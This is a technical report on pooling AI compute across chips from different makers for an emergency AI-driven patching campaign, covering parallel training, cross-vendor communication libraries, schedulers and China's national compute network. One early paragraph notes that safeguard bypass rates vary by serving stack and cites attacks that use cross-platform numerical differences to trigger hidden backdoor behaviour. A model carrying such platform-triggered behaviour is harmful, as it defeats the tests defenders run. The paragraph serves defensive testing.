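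In October 2025, OpenAI tested each type of hardware it used for Codex, its coding agent, while looking into complaints about the product. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the tests found slight performance problems on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed from the fleet. An emergency effort to pool compute might prefer to keep such machines and give them easier work.

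Small losses in quality take many tests to detect. Suppose a model completes 80% of tasks on its original chip. At the usual 5% significance level, testers would need about 300 tasks on each chip for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 70%. To detect a fall to 78%, they would need about 6,500.

Comparing probabilities is more efficient because a single long answer provides thousands of measurements. Engineers can feed a saved answer from the original chip through the model on the new one and check how probable each token is there. Pape and colleagues found that most serving programs stayed within about 1% of the reference probabilities up to the point where the answers diverged, so a much larger gap would be a warning sign. This comparison can miss faults in the step that picks a token, such as Anthropic's compiler fault, so engineers also need to run complete tasks at realistic batch sizes.

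Safety tests also need to be run on the hardware and software that will serve the model. Pape and colleagues found that the rate at which harmful prompts got past one model's safeguards varied by 8.9 percentage points between serving programs on the same GPU. They also cite research in which attackers used numerical differences between platforms to activate hidden behaviour in a model. Such a model could behave well on the chip where defenders tested it but badly on another, which is a particular concern with open-weight models from unfamiliar sources.

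AI is making it cheaper to find faults in the underlying software. In *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*, Lebar (2026) reports spending over $10,000 on AI agents in one afternoon and finding hundreds of plausible bugs in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools. Some made the compiler produce wrong programs without warning. Days later, early experiments suggested that a newer Claude model might find each serious bug for about a fifth of the cost. Theorem Labs has shown that tests generated from a specification of the approximate sorting method would have caught Anthropic's compiler fault.

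### Why patching can tolerate small differences

Much of a patching campaign doesn't require closely matching answers from different chips, because defenders can check each flaw and patch with tests. The tests run on ordinary processors, so their results don't depend on how an accelerator rounds numbers. If moving the model to a different chip lowered its success rate from 80% to 79.4%, about the average difference Roig found between Nvidia and AMD chips, the fleet would lose less than 1% of its useful work.

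Variation between answers can even help. If a model finds a particular flaw in 30% of its attempts, a second independent attempt raises the chance of finding it to 51%, while an exact repeat adds nothing. Operators normally let agents choose some tokens at random anyway, so they would gain little by paying to make answers identical across chips.

Even a patch that passes every test can leave a similar flaw open or break something the tests don't cover. Tests also can't show how many flaws the agents miss because of a faulty port. Organisers could measure this by hiding known flaws in some of the code they send to each fleet and comparing how many each fleet's agents find.

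## Running one computation on chips from several makers

Independent copies of a model can round numbers differently without much harm. Differences between makers matter much more when chips share one computation, because the chips need each other's results, often many times a second. A patching campaign would rarely need to split a computation across different makers' chips. Much of the public research on doing so comes from China, where American export rules make it hard to build large clusters from Nvidia GPUs alone.

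### Dividing a training run among chips

Large training runs usually combine data, tensor and pipeline parallelism. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes different text. At the end of every step, the groups add up their gradients, the numbers that show how each weight should change, so all copies stay identical.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices in every layer among several chips. Each chip computes part of the result, and the chips must combine their parts before the next operation can begin.

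Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips, called a stage, a few consecutive layers of the model. Each stage passes its output to the next. Operators divide each batch of text into microbatches so that all the stages can work at the same time.

These methods send very different amounts of data. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *H2*, trained a model with 100 billion weights and 96 layers that represents each token as 8,192 numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the intermediate results for a microbatch of 4,096 tokens take up about 67 megabytes (MB). If a step had 128 microbatches, one copy of this model would exchange roughly the following amounts:

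| Method | What the chips exchange | How often | Data per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | partial results within a layer | four times per layer for each microbatch | 3,300 GB |
| Data parallelism | gradients for every weight | once per step | 200 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | results passed forward and corrections passed back | twice per microbatch at each boundary between stages | 17 GB per boundary |

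Operators therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack. A boundary between pipeline stages carries the least data, and each transfer has only one sender and one receiver. Most systems that mix chips from different makers switch chip types at such a boundary.

### Why the makers' communication libraries are incompatible

Tensor and data parallelism depend on collective operations, which involve many chips at once. The most important is all-reduce, which adds up the corresponding numbers from every chip and gives every chip the totals. NCCL and RCCL run these operations as kernels on the GPUs. Each library's kernels use its own maker's programming tools, fast links and signals for when data is ready, so the two libraries can't take part in the same exchange.

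Engineers also tune each library to particular hardware. Zhang and colleagues report that RCCL on Meta's AMD GPUs was at first half as fast as NCCL. Meta brought it to within 10–15% of NCCL's speed by changing the network transport, the GPU kernels and the way messages travel. Using one network connection instead of several gave 30% more bandwidth when every chip sent data to every other, but exchanges around a ring still needed four connections. A library for all makers' chips would have to repeat this tuning for each combination of hardware.

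Gloo, an older open-source library, avoids the incompatibility by copying data from the accelerator to the server's main memory, sending it over the network and copying it to the accelerator at the other end. This works with almost any chip, but the extra copying is slow.

*HetCCL* (Wang, Chang et al., 2026) describes a faster method. Different makers' servers usually have incompatible internal links, but they can share a standard network that supports remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read and write an accelerator's memory directly. In HetCCL, the server's processor starts and tracks each transfer, but the data never passes through main memory.

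All-reduce also requires addition, and writing a separate addition kernel for every chip would take a lot of work. HetCCL avoids this by using the makers' own libraries. Each maker's chips first combine their numbers among themselves, and the groups then exchange the results over the network. HetCCL places the incoming numbers on different chips from the local numbers they must be added to, so the maker's library can add the two sets as if both had come from that maker's chips. A last exchange inside each group distributes the total.

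Wang and colleagues tested this with Nvidia's A800 and chips from three unnamed makers. They put HetCCL's bandwidth at 17 to 19 times Gloo's, although their test of transfers between pairs of chips shows a gain of just over six times. Gathering data from all the chips ran at 86–98% of the speed of the slower maker's library on its own chips. All-reduce reached at most 71%, because HetCCL's way of adding data needs more exchanges within each group. This is another reason to put the boundary between makers in the pipeline, which doesn't need all-reduce.

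The gains in training were much smaller because the chips spent most of their time computing. Compared with Gloo, HetCCL shortened each step by 9.1% for a model with 3 billion weights and 16.9% for one with 8 billion. Training larger models on more chips usually involves more communication time, so the gains might be larger there, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

In their tests, two Nvidia servers and two from another maker together trained the 8-billion-weight model 56% faster than two Nvidia servers alone and 64% faster than two of the other maker's alone. That is about 80% of the combined speed of the two pairs running separately. Doubling the mixed cluster to eight servers raised throughput by at most another 51%.

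*Joint Training on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from pairing chips with similar performance. The mixed cluster joined a server of eight Nvidia H200s to one of eight AMD MI325Xs. When training models with 7 and 8 billion weights, it reached 94% and 98% of the H200s' throughput and slightly exceeded that of the AMD GPUs alone. If these are rates per GPU, as the paper's wording implies, mixing reduced the two servers' combined speed by less than 2%.

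That result depended on giving the AMD GPUs fewer layers. Hu and colleagues warn that a poor split can make the mixed cluster slower than its slowest server working alone. They also say that training often hung during development and needed extensive debugging to become stable. They work for the company Zettabyte AI and tested only two servers.

### A model with 100 billion weights on four types of chip

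H2, a system from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is a much larger test. It combined up to four chip types, which Tang and colleagues call A, B, C and D without naming their makers. Common software lets the same PyTorch program run on all of them, and a communication library similar to HetCCL transfers data directly between different chip types. Each pipeline stage contains only one chip type. The system measures how fast each type runs a layer, then searches for the best number of layers to assign to each type and the best way to divide them. The search took about five seconds for four types.

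Tang and colleagues first trained the model on 256 chips of each type separately:

| Chip | Peak 16-bit rate compared with Nvidia's A100 | Memory (GB) | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 to 1 times | 96 | 136.9 |
| B | 0.5 to 1 times | 64 | 143.7 |
| C | less than 0.5 times | 32 | 46.2 |
| D | 1.5 to 2 times | 32 | 99.5 |

They then compared each mixed cluster's throughput with the sum of the separate clusters' throughputs. One chip each of types A, B and C, working separately, would process a total of 326.8 tokens per second. If the chips divided the work equally, all three would be limited to Chip C's speed, so they would process 3 × 46.2 = 138.6 tokens per second, or 42% of the sum. One Chip B alone is faster than that, so a badly balanced pool could be slower than its best cluster on its own.

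H2 did far better than an equal split:

| Mixed cluster | Batch size (million tokens) | Throughput compared with the sum of separate clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 768 chips (A, B and C) | 6 | 109% |
| 768 chips (A, B and C) | 2 | 90% |
| 1,024 chips (all four types) | 8 | 104% |
| 1,024 chips (all four types) | 2 | 77% |

Each separate cluster used a batch of 2 million tokens. The smaller mixed batches are also 2 million tokens, while the larger ones equal the sum of the separate clusters' batches.

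Mixing can exceed 100% because it lets each chip do the work that suits its memory. Early pipeline stages hold more intermediate results while they wait for corrections to come back, so H2 assigns these stages to Chip A, which has plenty of memory. Chip B takes later stages, where it no longer has to discard intermediate results and recalculate them, as it did when training the whole model alone. The gain over 100% therefore reflects how poorly the model fitted some of the separate clusters. With a smaller model, the separate clusters would probably do better and mixing would help less.

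Most of the drop with the smaller batch seems to come from the length of the pipeline. The later stages are idle until the first microbatch reaches them, and the early ones are idle at the end. If all stages are equally fast:

share of time in useful work = microbatches ÷ (microbatches + stages − 1)

The separate runs on chips A and B each used 16 pipeline stages and four copies of the model. Extending that layout to 768 chips would give 48 stages. With one text sequence per microbatch, each copy would process 128 microbatches for a batch of 2 million tokens and 384 for a batch of 6 million. By the formula, useful time would be 73% with the smaller batch and 89% with the larger, so the smaller batch should reduce throughput by 18%. For 1,024 chips and 64 stages, the formula predicts a drop of 25%. The measured drops were 18% and 26%. H2 may have used different layouts, but the close match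 suggests that identical chips in an equally long pipeline would have lost about as much throughput.

Developers can't always avoid this loss by using larger batches, because beyond some size each extra token in a batch contributes less to learning. But frontier developers already use very large batches. DeepSeek V3's, for example, contained over 250 times as many text sequences as the model had layers (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *ETH*).

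The batch size also determines how much an extra fleet contributes. When the batch grew with the cluster, adding the 256 D chips raised the mixed cluster's speed from about 91,000 to 114,000 tokens per second, a gain equal to 89% of the speed those chips achieved alone. With the batch fixed at 2 million tokens, they added about 10,000 tokens per second, or 38%.

All these percentages are relative to the speed each cluster achieved, and some chips ran far below their peak. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so Chip D's 99.5 tokens per second amount to about 60 trillion useful FLOP/s, only 10–13% of its peak. Chip D had too little memory for the model, so some data was moved to the server's main memory and each layer was split across eight chips, both of which slowed it down. By the same calculation, the four-type cluster that reached 104% of the separate total used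 between 19% and 34% of its chips' combined peak. Anyone who planned the run from the chips' specifications would greatly overestimate its speed.

Tang and colleagues also varied the design in a run with 384 A chips and 1,024 B chips. Sending data through the servers' main memory instead of directly made each step 10% longer, while dividing the layers evenly among stages made it 26% longer. Balancing the work therefore mattered more than direct communication, even though A and B differ by only 5% in measured speed. Another run combined 2,432 chips of these two types. The best result in any of the experiments was 116% of the total for the chips run separately.

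The evidence that the chips calculate correctly is more limited. Tang and colleagues trained a model with 20 billion weights for 300 steps on each chip type and compared its loss (the error that training reduces) with the loss on an A100. The average difference ranged from 0.4% for Chip A to 1.2% for Chip D, within the 1.5% limit they had set. Each chip type ran the test alone, so the results don't show whether rounding differences would build up in a long run that mixed chip types.

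### Balancing speed against memory

Assigning more layers to faster chips works only if those chips have enough memory. *MemX* (Meng, Sun and Zhu, 2026) reports two ways of dividing a 32-layer model between a chip with 32 GB of memory and another maker's chip with 64 GB. A split based on measured training speed gave 21 layers to the 32 GB chip, which ran out of memory. A split based on memory gave it eight, and it sat idle for 59% of each cycle while the 64 GB chip processed the other 24.

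Meng and colleagues say this second split achieved only 35% of the two chips' combined speed, but the loss was probably smaller, judging by their figures. The chips reached 70 and 86 trillion FLOP/s separately. With 24 of the 32 layers on the second chip, the pair should reach about 115 trillion, or 57 trillion per chip. Meng and colleagues measured 55 trillion, which is close to this average. If that is a rate per chip, the pair achieved about 70% of its combined speed. The team's planning software, MemX, eases the problem by making chips with little memory discard and recalculate more of their intermediate results, while chips with more memory keep them.

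Layers are also a coarse unit for dividing work. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model with 13 billion weights has five layers in each stage, so moving one layer changes a stage's load by 20%. Their system, ETH, builds several pipelines and gives the faster ones more text to process. The amount of text can be adjusted in much smaller steps, and it has little effect on memory because a pipeline handles only a few microbatches at a time.

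ETH trained models with up to 175 billion weights on as many as 1,024 chips. It was 1.2 to 2 times as fast as two earlier systems that balance only the layers. In a 2,000-step test on a model with 70 billion weights, the loss differed by only about 0.1% between methods. However, every cluster used chips from one maker, either different versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B or Nvidia's A100 with its consumer RTX 3090. Yu and colleagues also measured ETH against rival systems and not against the sum of separate clusters, so their speedups can't be compared with H2's percentages.

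Using ETH's method across makers would be harder because pipelines on different chips would have to add their gradients together at the end of each step. This is an all-reduce, which HetCCL ran at no more than 71% of the slower maker's speed. The method could still be worthwhile if each step involved enough computation, because the exchange happens only once per step.

### Training with less frequent exchanges

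Google has tested a form of data parallelism that doesn't require all the chips to stay synchronized, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The method divides a cluster into groups that each train their own copy of the model. In the background, the groups send pieces of their models to a program on ordinary processors, which combines whatever has arrived and sends the result back. A slow group doesn't hold up the others, and the method needs about a hundredth of the network bandwidth of standard data parallelism.

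One experiment trained a model with 2 billion weights on two generations of TPU. The slowest group of chips was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added another 10% of random variation. When every group had to wait for all the others, the chips did useful work 84% of the time. Without that requirement, they did useful work all the time, and the model scored about as well (55.3 against 54.4 on text tests and 37.0 against 37.6 on tests with images). That run included a short pause to let more groups contribute to each update; without the pause, the scores fell to 51.4 and 25.7.

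Because the exchange passes through ordinary processors, accelerators from different makers could in principle take part without a shared communication library. Douillard and colleagues tested only TPUs, and their largest model had 9 billion weights. The method also requires every group to have enough memory to train a complete copy of the model, a requirement that pipelines avoid.

### Separating generation from training

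Reinforcement learning is easy to split between different kinds of chips because one fleet can generate the attempts, which is mostly decode, while another does the training. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) adds that borrowed chips are safer for generation than for training. Losing a generation chip interrupts an attempt in progress, whereas losing a training chip can interrupt the whole step.

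In *Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion weights on Nvidia H800s, while other H800s and chips from Huawei and Iluvatar generated the attempts it learned from. The H800 has about ten times the Iluvatar chip's peak arithmetic rate but only four times its memory bandwidth, so the Iluvatar chip is more useful for generation than you would expect from its peak arithmetic rate. Their scheduler, CadenceRL, gives long conversations to the H800s and large batches of short ones to the cheaper chips. It can move an unfinished attempt between clusters by sending the text and having the new chip recompute the key-value cache, so the chips don't need a common cache layout.

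CadenceRL generated up to 48% more tokens per second than the best competing scheduler and cut the time within which 95% of attempts finished by up to 64%. These gains come from better scheduling of the same pool, so they don't measure how much of the chips' separate capacity the pool retained. In a test of 30 training rounds, the model improved at about the same rate under every scheduling method.

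A link of only 20 gigabits per second connected the two fleets. At that speed, sending 8 billion 16-bit weights to a generating cluster takes about six seconds. Sending the hypothetical model's 2 trillion weights at 8 bits each would take about 13 minutes, so developers would need a faster link or less frequent updates. They would also have to correct for differences in the probabilities that the two fleets compute for the same tokens. *HetRL* (2025), which describes a system for reinforcement learning on mixed hardware, leaves the effect of such precision differences to future work. Its tests used three types of GPU, all from Nvidia.

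### Splitting one request between two chips

Operators can also increase throughput by splitting a single request, with one type of chip handling prefill and another decode. Suppose an H100 takes one second to prefill a request and one second to decode it. At the roofline rates given earlier for a batch of 32 users, an H20 would need 6.7 seconds for prefill but only 0.84 seconds for decode. If each chip handled whole requests, the two together would complete about 0.63 requests per second. If the H100 did all the prefill and the H20 all the decode, they could complete one per second, or 58% more.

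The chip doing prefill has to send its key-value cache to the chip doing decode. For the 88,000-token conversation used earlier, the cache is about 3.5 GB, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can carry in 0.28 seconds. An agent writing 413 tokens at 30 tokens per second takes about 14 seconds, so the transfer adds little delay. The software must also convert the cache if the two chips arrange it differently or store it in different number formats.

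Wang and colleagues tried this with a model of 7 billion weights on an Nvidia A800 and another maker's chip. Sending the cache directly with HetCCL cut the wait for the first token by 65% and raised output by 19%, compared with copying it through main memory. The mixed pair still produced a third less than two A800s, which the team attributes to the other chip's processing speed. Before adopting a mixed pair, operators would need to compare it with running two separate copies of the model. For a patching campaign with many independent tasks, separate copies would often be simpler.

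### The gap between these tests and frontier training

None of the tests above combined TPUs or Trainium chips with GPUs in one computation. This is a large gap, since TPUs and Trainium2 provided almost a quarter of the world's compute at the end of 2025. HetCCL's direct transfers require software that lets a network card access the accelerator's memory. XLA schedules a TPU's communication in advance, so a connection to GPUs would probably have to go through the servers' main memory.

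That detour might be acceptable at a pipeline boundary. A 100-gigabit link takes about 5 milliseconds to transfer 67 MB, and each stage in H2's 1,024-chip run with the larger batch had roughly 130 milliseconds per microbatch. Tensor parallelism between TPUs and GPUs would be impractical because it sends about 200 times as much data as one pipeline boundary does, and the chips must wait for each exchange.

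The mixed clusters are also small. H2's 1,024 chips have the same combined peak 16-bit throughput as 200 to 360 H100s, while Nvidia's latest MLPerf training entry used 10,240 newer GPUs. Larger clusters have more frequent failures. In a simulation by Douillard and colleagues, each chip failed once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips in a single synchronised run, the cluster did useful work 58% of the time, even though it could continue without the failed chips. Dividing the cluster into eight loosely connected groups raised this to 88%. The simulation suggests that a very large mixed run should have few points where every chip must wait for the others.

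Frontier models also have features that these experiments leave out. H2 trained a model that uses all its weights for every token, and ETH doesn't yet work out how to divide a mixture-of-experts model's experts among chips. The traffic between experts changes with the text, so a layout that balances the work at one moment may not do so later. Douillard and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models with their looser method, but only with up to 3.8 billion weights active per token and without mixing chips from different makers.

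The tests were also short. Hu and colleagues measured 500 steps and Yu and colleagues 2,000, whereas a frontier run can last for months. A long run would have to continue through software updates and hardware failures on every type of chip, and engineers would have to work out which of several software stacks had caused any rise in the loss. If a training run had to start within days, the organisers would probably do better to use the largest available cluster of one chip type and give the other fleets work that doesn't have to be synchronised with it, such as generating attempts for reinforcement learning.

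## Schemes that schedule work across providers

Work that doesn't have to be synchronised can go to whichever provider has suitable chips free, an arrangement called scheduling-level pooling. A broker, a service between users and several providers, can choose the provider for each job. Every job runs from start to finish on one type of chip, so different types of accelerator never have to exchange data while they compute. In a patching campaign, a job could be as large as searching a whole operating system for flaws or as small as a single request to a model.

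### What a broker has to know and what it can hide

To place a job well, a broker needs matching information about the job and about each fleet:

| | About the job | About each fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Software | which chips the program already runs on | chip type and software versions |
| Memory | size and number format of the model, length of conversations | memory per chip and per scale-up domain |
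| Speed | deadline, and whether anyone is waiting for the answer | measured speed on this model |
| Links | number of chips per copy and traffic between them | size of the scale-up domain, speed of the scale-out network |
| Data | size, location and any limits on where it may go | connection to the site |
| Cost | budget | price and number of free chips |

A broker can spare users from dealing with separate accounts and bills, the location of the site, and the commands that copy files and start machines. It can also restart a job elsewhere if a site fails. But a program that depends on a particular software stack still needs that stack wherever it runs. Developers usually ship programs in containers, packages that include the libraries a program needs. A container with CUDA libraries won't run on a Huawei Ascend chip, though if the developer had also made a container for Ascend, a broker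 could choose the right one.

*东数西算算网协同调度业务场景白皮书* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from China's Purple Mountain Laboratories, describes how such a broker would work. Each provider registers details of its hardware, such as processor cores, memory and GPU performance, and then keeps reporting what is free. When a user submits a job, the broker picks a site, reserves network capacity, copies the data and starts the program. In one version, a provider with its own scheduler tries its own chips first and passes on only the work it can't fit. The broker then leaves that provider out of its search so the two schedulers don't keep sending the same job back and forth.

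The network behind this design links China's eight national computing hubs at 400 gigabits per second, fast enough to copy the hypothetical model's 2 trillion weights in 40 seconds.

Luo and colleagues want users to get computing power without having to understand the hardware. But for a training job, their design has the user specify the number and model of GPUs and the framework. The user has therefore already chosen a software stack, and the broker only has to find a site that offers it.

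Real schedulers may have even less information about the chips. The Xiamen municipal government's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025) lists what the Chinese city's computing centres must report to its scheduling platform. The record for each accelerator gives its brand, model and rated speed, or the highest speed if the maker gives a range. It has no field for the number format that speed applies to, the chip's memory or its software version. A broker could look up the memory from the model name, but it would have to find out separately whether a particular program runs on the chip.

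The platform's overall utilisation figure measures the share of compute that customers have leased, so GPUs that are leased but idle still count as utilised. Centres separately report how busy each customer's GPUs are every hour, which would be more useful to anyone looking for spare capacity in an emergency.

### Why a broker can leave chips idle

A broker can't fill idle chips if the waiting jobs run only on another type. Suppose a network has 60 units of Nvidia compute and 40 of Huawei compute. Customers want 80 units for programs that need Nvidia's CUDA and 10 for programs written for CANN, Huawei's software stack. Even the best possible broker can serve only 70 units. The remaining 20 units of CUDA work wait while 30 units of Huawei compute sit idle.

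If a quarter of the CUDA work were ported and ran at full speed, the 20 waiting units could move to the Huawei chips and none would be left waiting. If the ported work ran at half speed, the 30 units of idle capacity would do only 15 units of work, and 5 would still wait. A pool can therefore gain a lot from making some of its work portable, and organisers should start with the programs that use the most compute.

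### China's national computing network

China is trying to build nationwide compute brokers. Its compute became unusually scattered after the United States tightened export controls in 2023. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, which summarised an investigation by the Chinese magazine *Caijing*, the controls kept leading technology companies from buying enough advanced chips, while local governments built AI computing centres to attract investment. Companies from unrelated industries, including makers of dyes and monosodium glutamate, also began leasing out servers.

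Many of the new centres found too few customers. Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power* reported in 2025 that many were idle or running at 20–30% of capacity. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was working with the three state telecom companies on a single cloud service to sell the surplus capacity.

w.media's *China to build national cloud service to sell excess computing power* (2025), which relays a Reuters investigation, describes two technical obstacles. The first is delay. The government wanted data to reach users within 20 milliseconds, but many remote centres had missed that target. This would hardly matter to a patching campaign, whose agents would take many seconds to write each answer.

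The other obstacle is the mixture of Nvidia chips and Chinese ones such as Huawei's Ascend. Chen Yili, an engineer at a research institute under the ministry, said users "do not need to worry about what chips are at the bottom layer" and could state how much computing and network capacity they needed. Tom's Hardware was more sceptical, arguing that centres using Nvidia's CUDA software and centres using Huawei's CANN couldn't form one seamless cloud. The service might have to let customers choose their hardware, which would help fill the Nvidia centres more than the Huawei ones.

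### Standards and platforms since 2025

MIIT's action plan for interconnecting computing power (*算力互联互通行动计划*) aimed to schedule work across different owners, regions and chip architectures by 2026, and to connect most of the country's public compute in a standard way by 2028. Every resource gets an identifier that records its owner, sector, location, type and specification. Providers would also adopt common interfaces so that programs and data could move between them more easily.

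The plan treats porting as separate from the identifiers and scheduling systems, and calls for kernel libraries and development frameworks for chips with new architectures. MIIT's *算力强基揭榜行动任务榜单*, a list of research challenges, has similar aims for 2026. One is a platform that would hide hardware differences and give developers a single programming interface for trillion-parameter models. Another is a system for scheduling tasks across different kinds of chips in different regions. The ministry offered support to companies and institutes willing to develop these technologies, which suggests that it didn't consider the problem solved.

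Scheduling mostly involves registering providers and matching them to users' requests. The Shanghai municipal government's *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案* is a scheme for building regional and industry nodes of the national network. Under this scheme, a provider registers, receives an identifier and connects through a standard interface. A user then submits a request, and the node searches for compute and network connections that fit it. The workflow has no step for adapting the user's program to the chips the node finds.

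People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026) quotes Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, as saying that tasks need to go to sites according to urgency, budget and "required chip types". Matching tasks to chip types is quite different from Chen's hope that users could ignore the chips. Zhang also said it was still undecided whether the network needs a single scheduling authority and how providers should share the income.

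### What the network has achieved so far

The clearest progress is in monitoring. In September 2026, the state news agency Xinhua reported that China's national computing platform could now monitor compute across all 31 provinces and regions of the mainland (Zhou, *我国实现一体化算力统筹监测*). A guide to the system of computing standards was still in preparation. A separate trial platform, run by the National Data Administration, covered 1.45 million PFLOPS (quadrillion operations per second) of AI compute by late August, and more than 20 scheduling organisations had joined it, according to Yicai's *全国一体化算力网加快构建 20余家算力调度主体入驻* (2026).

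That platform measures compute in 16-bit operations. An H100 can perform about 990 trillion of these per second, so the monitored compute equals about 1.5 million H100s at peak speed. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) gives the country's total AI compute in June as 2,185 quintillion operations per second, up 177% in a year. If that figure also refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.2 million H100s, and the trial platform covers about two thirds of it. People's Daily put the share at 72% in early June, so China may be building compute faster than it is connecting it.

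The national computing platform also works as a marketplace. China Daily reported that it had over 10,000 business users, 200 providers and 2,000 computing products by September. In October, Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026) said the platform had achieved nationwide "monitoring and coordination" and offered developers compute on demand.

These figures show that providers can report their capacity and that users can find it. They don't show how many jobs ran, or how many moved to a type of chip their developers hadn't planned for. Some probably did move, especially jobs built on popular open-weight models, but the number of registered users or listed products is weak evidence. Similarly, China Telecom said in China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) that its Triless system simplifies scheduling across different types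 of chips, but it gave no results.

There is better evidence of completed ports. The National Supercomputing Internet, a network that joined the trial platform in August, has over 250,000 GPUs and has adapted and optimised more than 1,800 open models, according to TMTPost's *国家超算互联网入驻国家数据局算力网监测调度试验验证平台* (2026). Users can run these models without porting them first. The model count doesn't measure how fast the models run or how many of them work on each type of chip.

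Programs outside such a catalogue still have to be adapted. In June 2026 the Chinese Academy of Sciences launched a separate platform to automate moving code to Chinese GPUs. Its developers say in Global Times' *China launches 'yisuan computing ark' full-stack platform* (2026) that many scientific and industrial programs "are hard to run efficiently on domestic systems". The need for such a platform a year after the action plan supports the view that a scheduling network doesn't make programs portable.

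### Reducing the mix by rule

China may also reduce the variety of chips by controlling what new data centres buy. Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, relays a Bloomberg report of a draft plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a national network of AI data centres. The plan would connect scattered facilities into one grid by 2028, mostly under China Mobile and China Telecom. Chinese suppliers would have to provide at least 80% of the core technology. According to Quartz, this threshold covers both hardware and software, including AI chips, and officials were still considering the arrangement.

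A rule about national origin would simplify scheduling only if the Chinese chips shared a software stack. Suppose a network is half Nvidia and half Huawei, so a program written for either stack can use 50% of it. If Huawei's share rose to 80%, a program written for CANN, Huawei's stack, could use 80%. But if four Chinese makers with incompatible stacks each supplied 20% and Nvidia supplied the rest, a program written for any one of the five stacks could use only 20%. China has several chip makers besides Huawei, including Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, so the rule could reduce the share of the network that each program can use.

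It would also take years to have much effect. The Nvidia chips already in Chinese data centres would presumably stay in use, and James (2026) warns in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* that China's limited chip output could hold the plan back. For now, a Chinese broker would still have to deal with both CUDA and CANN.

### Sky computing and SkyPilot

*From Cloud Computing to Sky Computing* (2021), by Ion Stoica and Scott Shenker of the University of California, Berkeley, approaches the same problem from the user's side. It proposes treating the world's clouds as one utility, much as the internet joins separate networks. A compatibility layer would let the same program run on any cloud, an intercloud layer would choose the cloud for each job, and a third layer of peering agreements would let clouds exchange data cheaply.

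Stoica and Shenker expected much of the compatibility layer to come from open-source software that already runs on every large cloud. This works well for databases and web servers, since most clouds offer similar processors, but less well for accelerators, because so much of their software is specific to one maker.

SkyPilot, an open-source tool that began at Berkeley, implements the intercloud layer. The user writes a short file that lists the acceptable accelerators and the commands that install the software and start the job. SkyPilot compares prices, looks for available machines, copies the files and runs the commands. If a cloud takes a machine back, SkyPilot can restart the job elsewhere. The program can then continue from its last saved state if its developer has arranged for that. SkyPilot can request Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia chips.

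SkyPilot lets a user list an H100 and a TPU as alternatives, but it doesn't translate the program between them. The user has to supply code that works on both, or a script that selects the right version. That still means replacing CUDA-specific code, custom kernels and often the parallel layout. In a demonstration published in 2023, SkyPilot's developers trained a language model on TPUs in Google's cloud and served it on Inferentia chips in Amazon's. This worked because each stage already had software for the chip it ran on.

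SkyPilot uses each cloud's existing interface and the customer's own accounts, so providers don't need to adopt common identifiers or join a national platform, as they do in the Chinese network. Organisers of a patching campaign could therefore start using it quickly, but they would reach only the chips that clouds were willing to rent to them. A registry like China's could include private fleets that are not normally rented out, if their owners agreed to join.

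### How researchers choose chips on Europe's public supercomputers

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), a public partnership that buys supercomputers and gives researchers time on them, relies mostly on people to match work to machines. Its LUMI system in Finland was built with AMD GPUs, while Leonardo in Italy and JUPITER in Germany have Nvidia GPUs. Applicants name the machine they want and explain why their program suits it. EuroHPC then reviews the request rather than automatically sending the job to whichever system is free.

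Researchers who aren't sure their code will run well can apply for a smaller allocation first. EuroHPC's benchmark access lets them measure performance on a particular machine, and its development access gives them time to adapt and optimise the code. EuroHPC also funds EPICURE, a project whose specialists help users port and tune their code. This process is too slow for an emergency, but it is sensible for researchers to port and measure a program before they ask for a large share of a machine.

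### Sending requests to models instead of jobs to chips

Chen's promise that users can ignore the chips is realistic when they need only answers from a model, because whoever runs the model has already dealt with kernels, number formats and layouts. Anthropic serves Claude this way from three chip families. China's national platform has connected more than 300 large models, and the ministry's identifiers can cover programming interfaces as well as hardware.

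A patching campaign would suit this arrangement well, because most of its work would be requests to one or a few models. A broker could send each new task to any fleet with a working copy of the model. It should usually keep an agent's session on the same fleet, since another fleet would have to recompute the key-value cache.

The broker would still need to know how well each copy works, or it could repeat Anthropic's 2025 fault of keeping some users on the wrong servers. A useful registry would list tested combinations of model, chip and software version, with the date of each copy's last test, its measured speed and the share of known flaws it found. The broker could then send difficult code to the most reliable copies and simpler work to the rest.

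## How much of the total one defensive effort could use

The obstacles to pooling suggest a pessimistic argument about how much AI compute defenders could use in an emergency:

1. The world's AI compute consists of chips with incompatible hardware and software.
2. A defensive effort needs one system that runs on all of them.
3. Making a system run on all of them takes longer than a crisis allows.
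4. The effort can therefore use only one fleet, meaning the chips of one type that a single provider runs.

Hardware and software differences severely limit how much of the world's compute a few kinds of defensive effort could use, such as training a new model. Google's TPUs were probably the largest fleet of compatible hardware at the end of 2025, and they made up only about 20% of the total. Most other kinds of defensive effort aren't limited to one fleet, usually because the work doesn't have to run as one system.

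### Whether the premises hold

Chip incompatibility only partly limits pooling, because about two thirds of the world's compute runs Nvidia's CUDA and belongs to many owners. Even an effort that used a single software stack could therefore draw on several providers' fleets.

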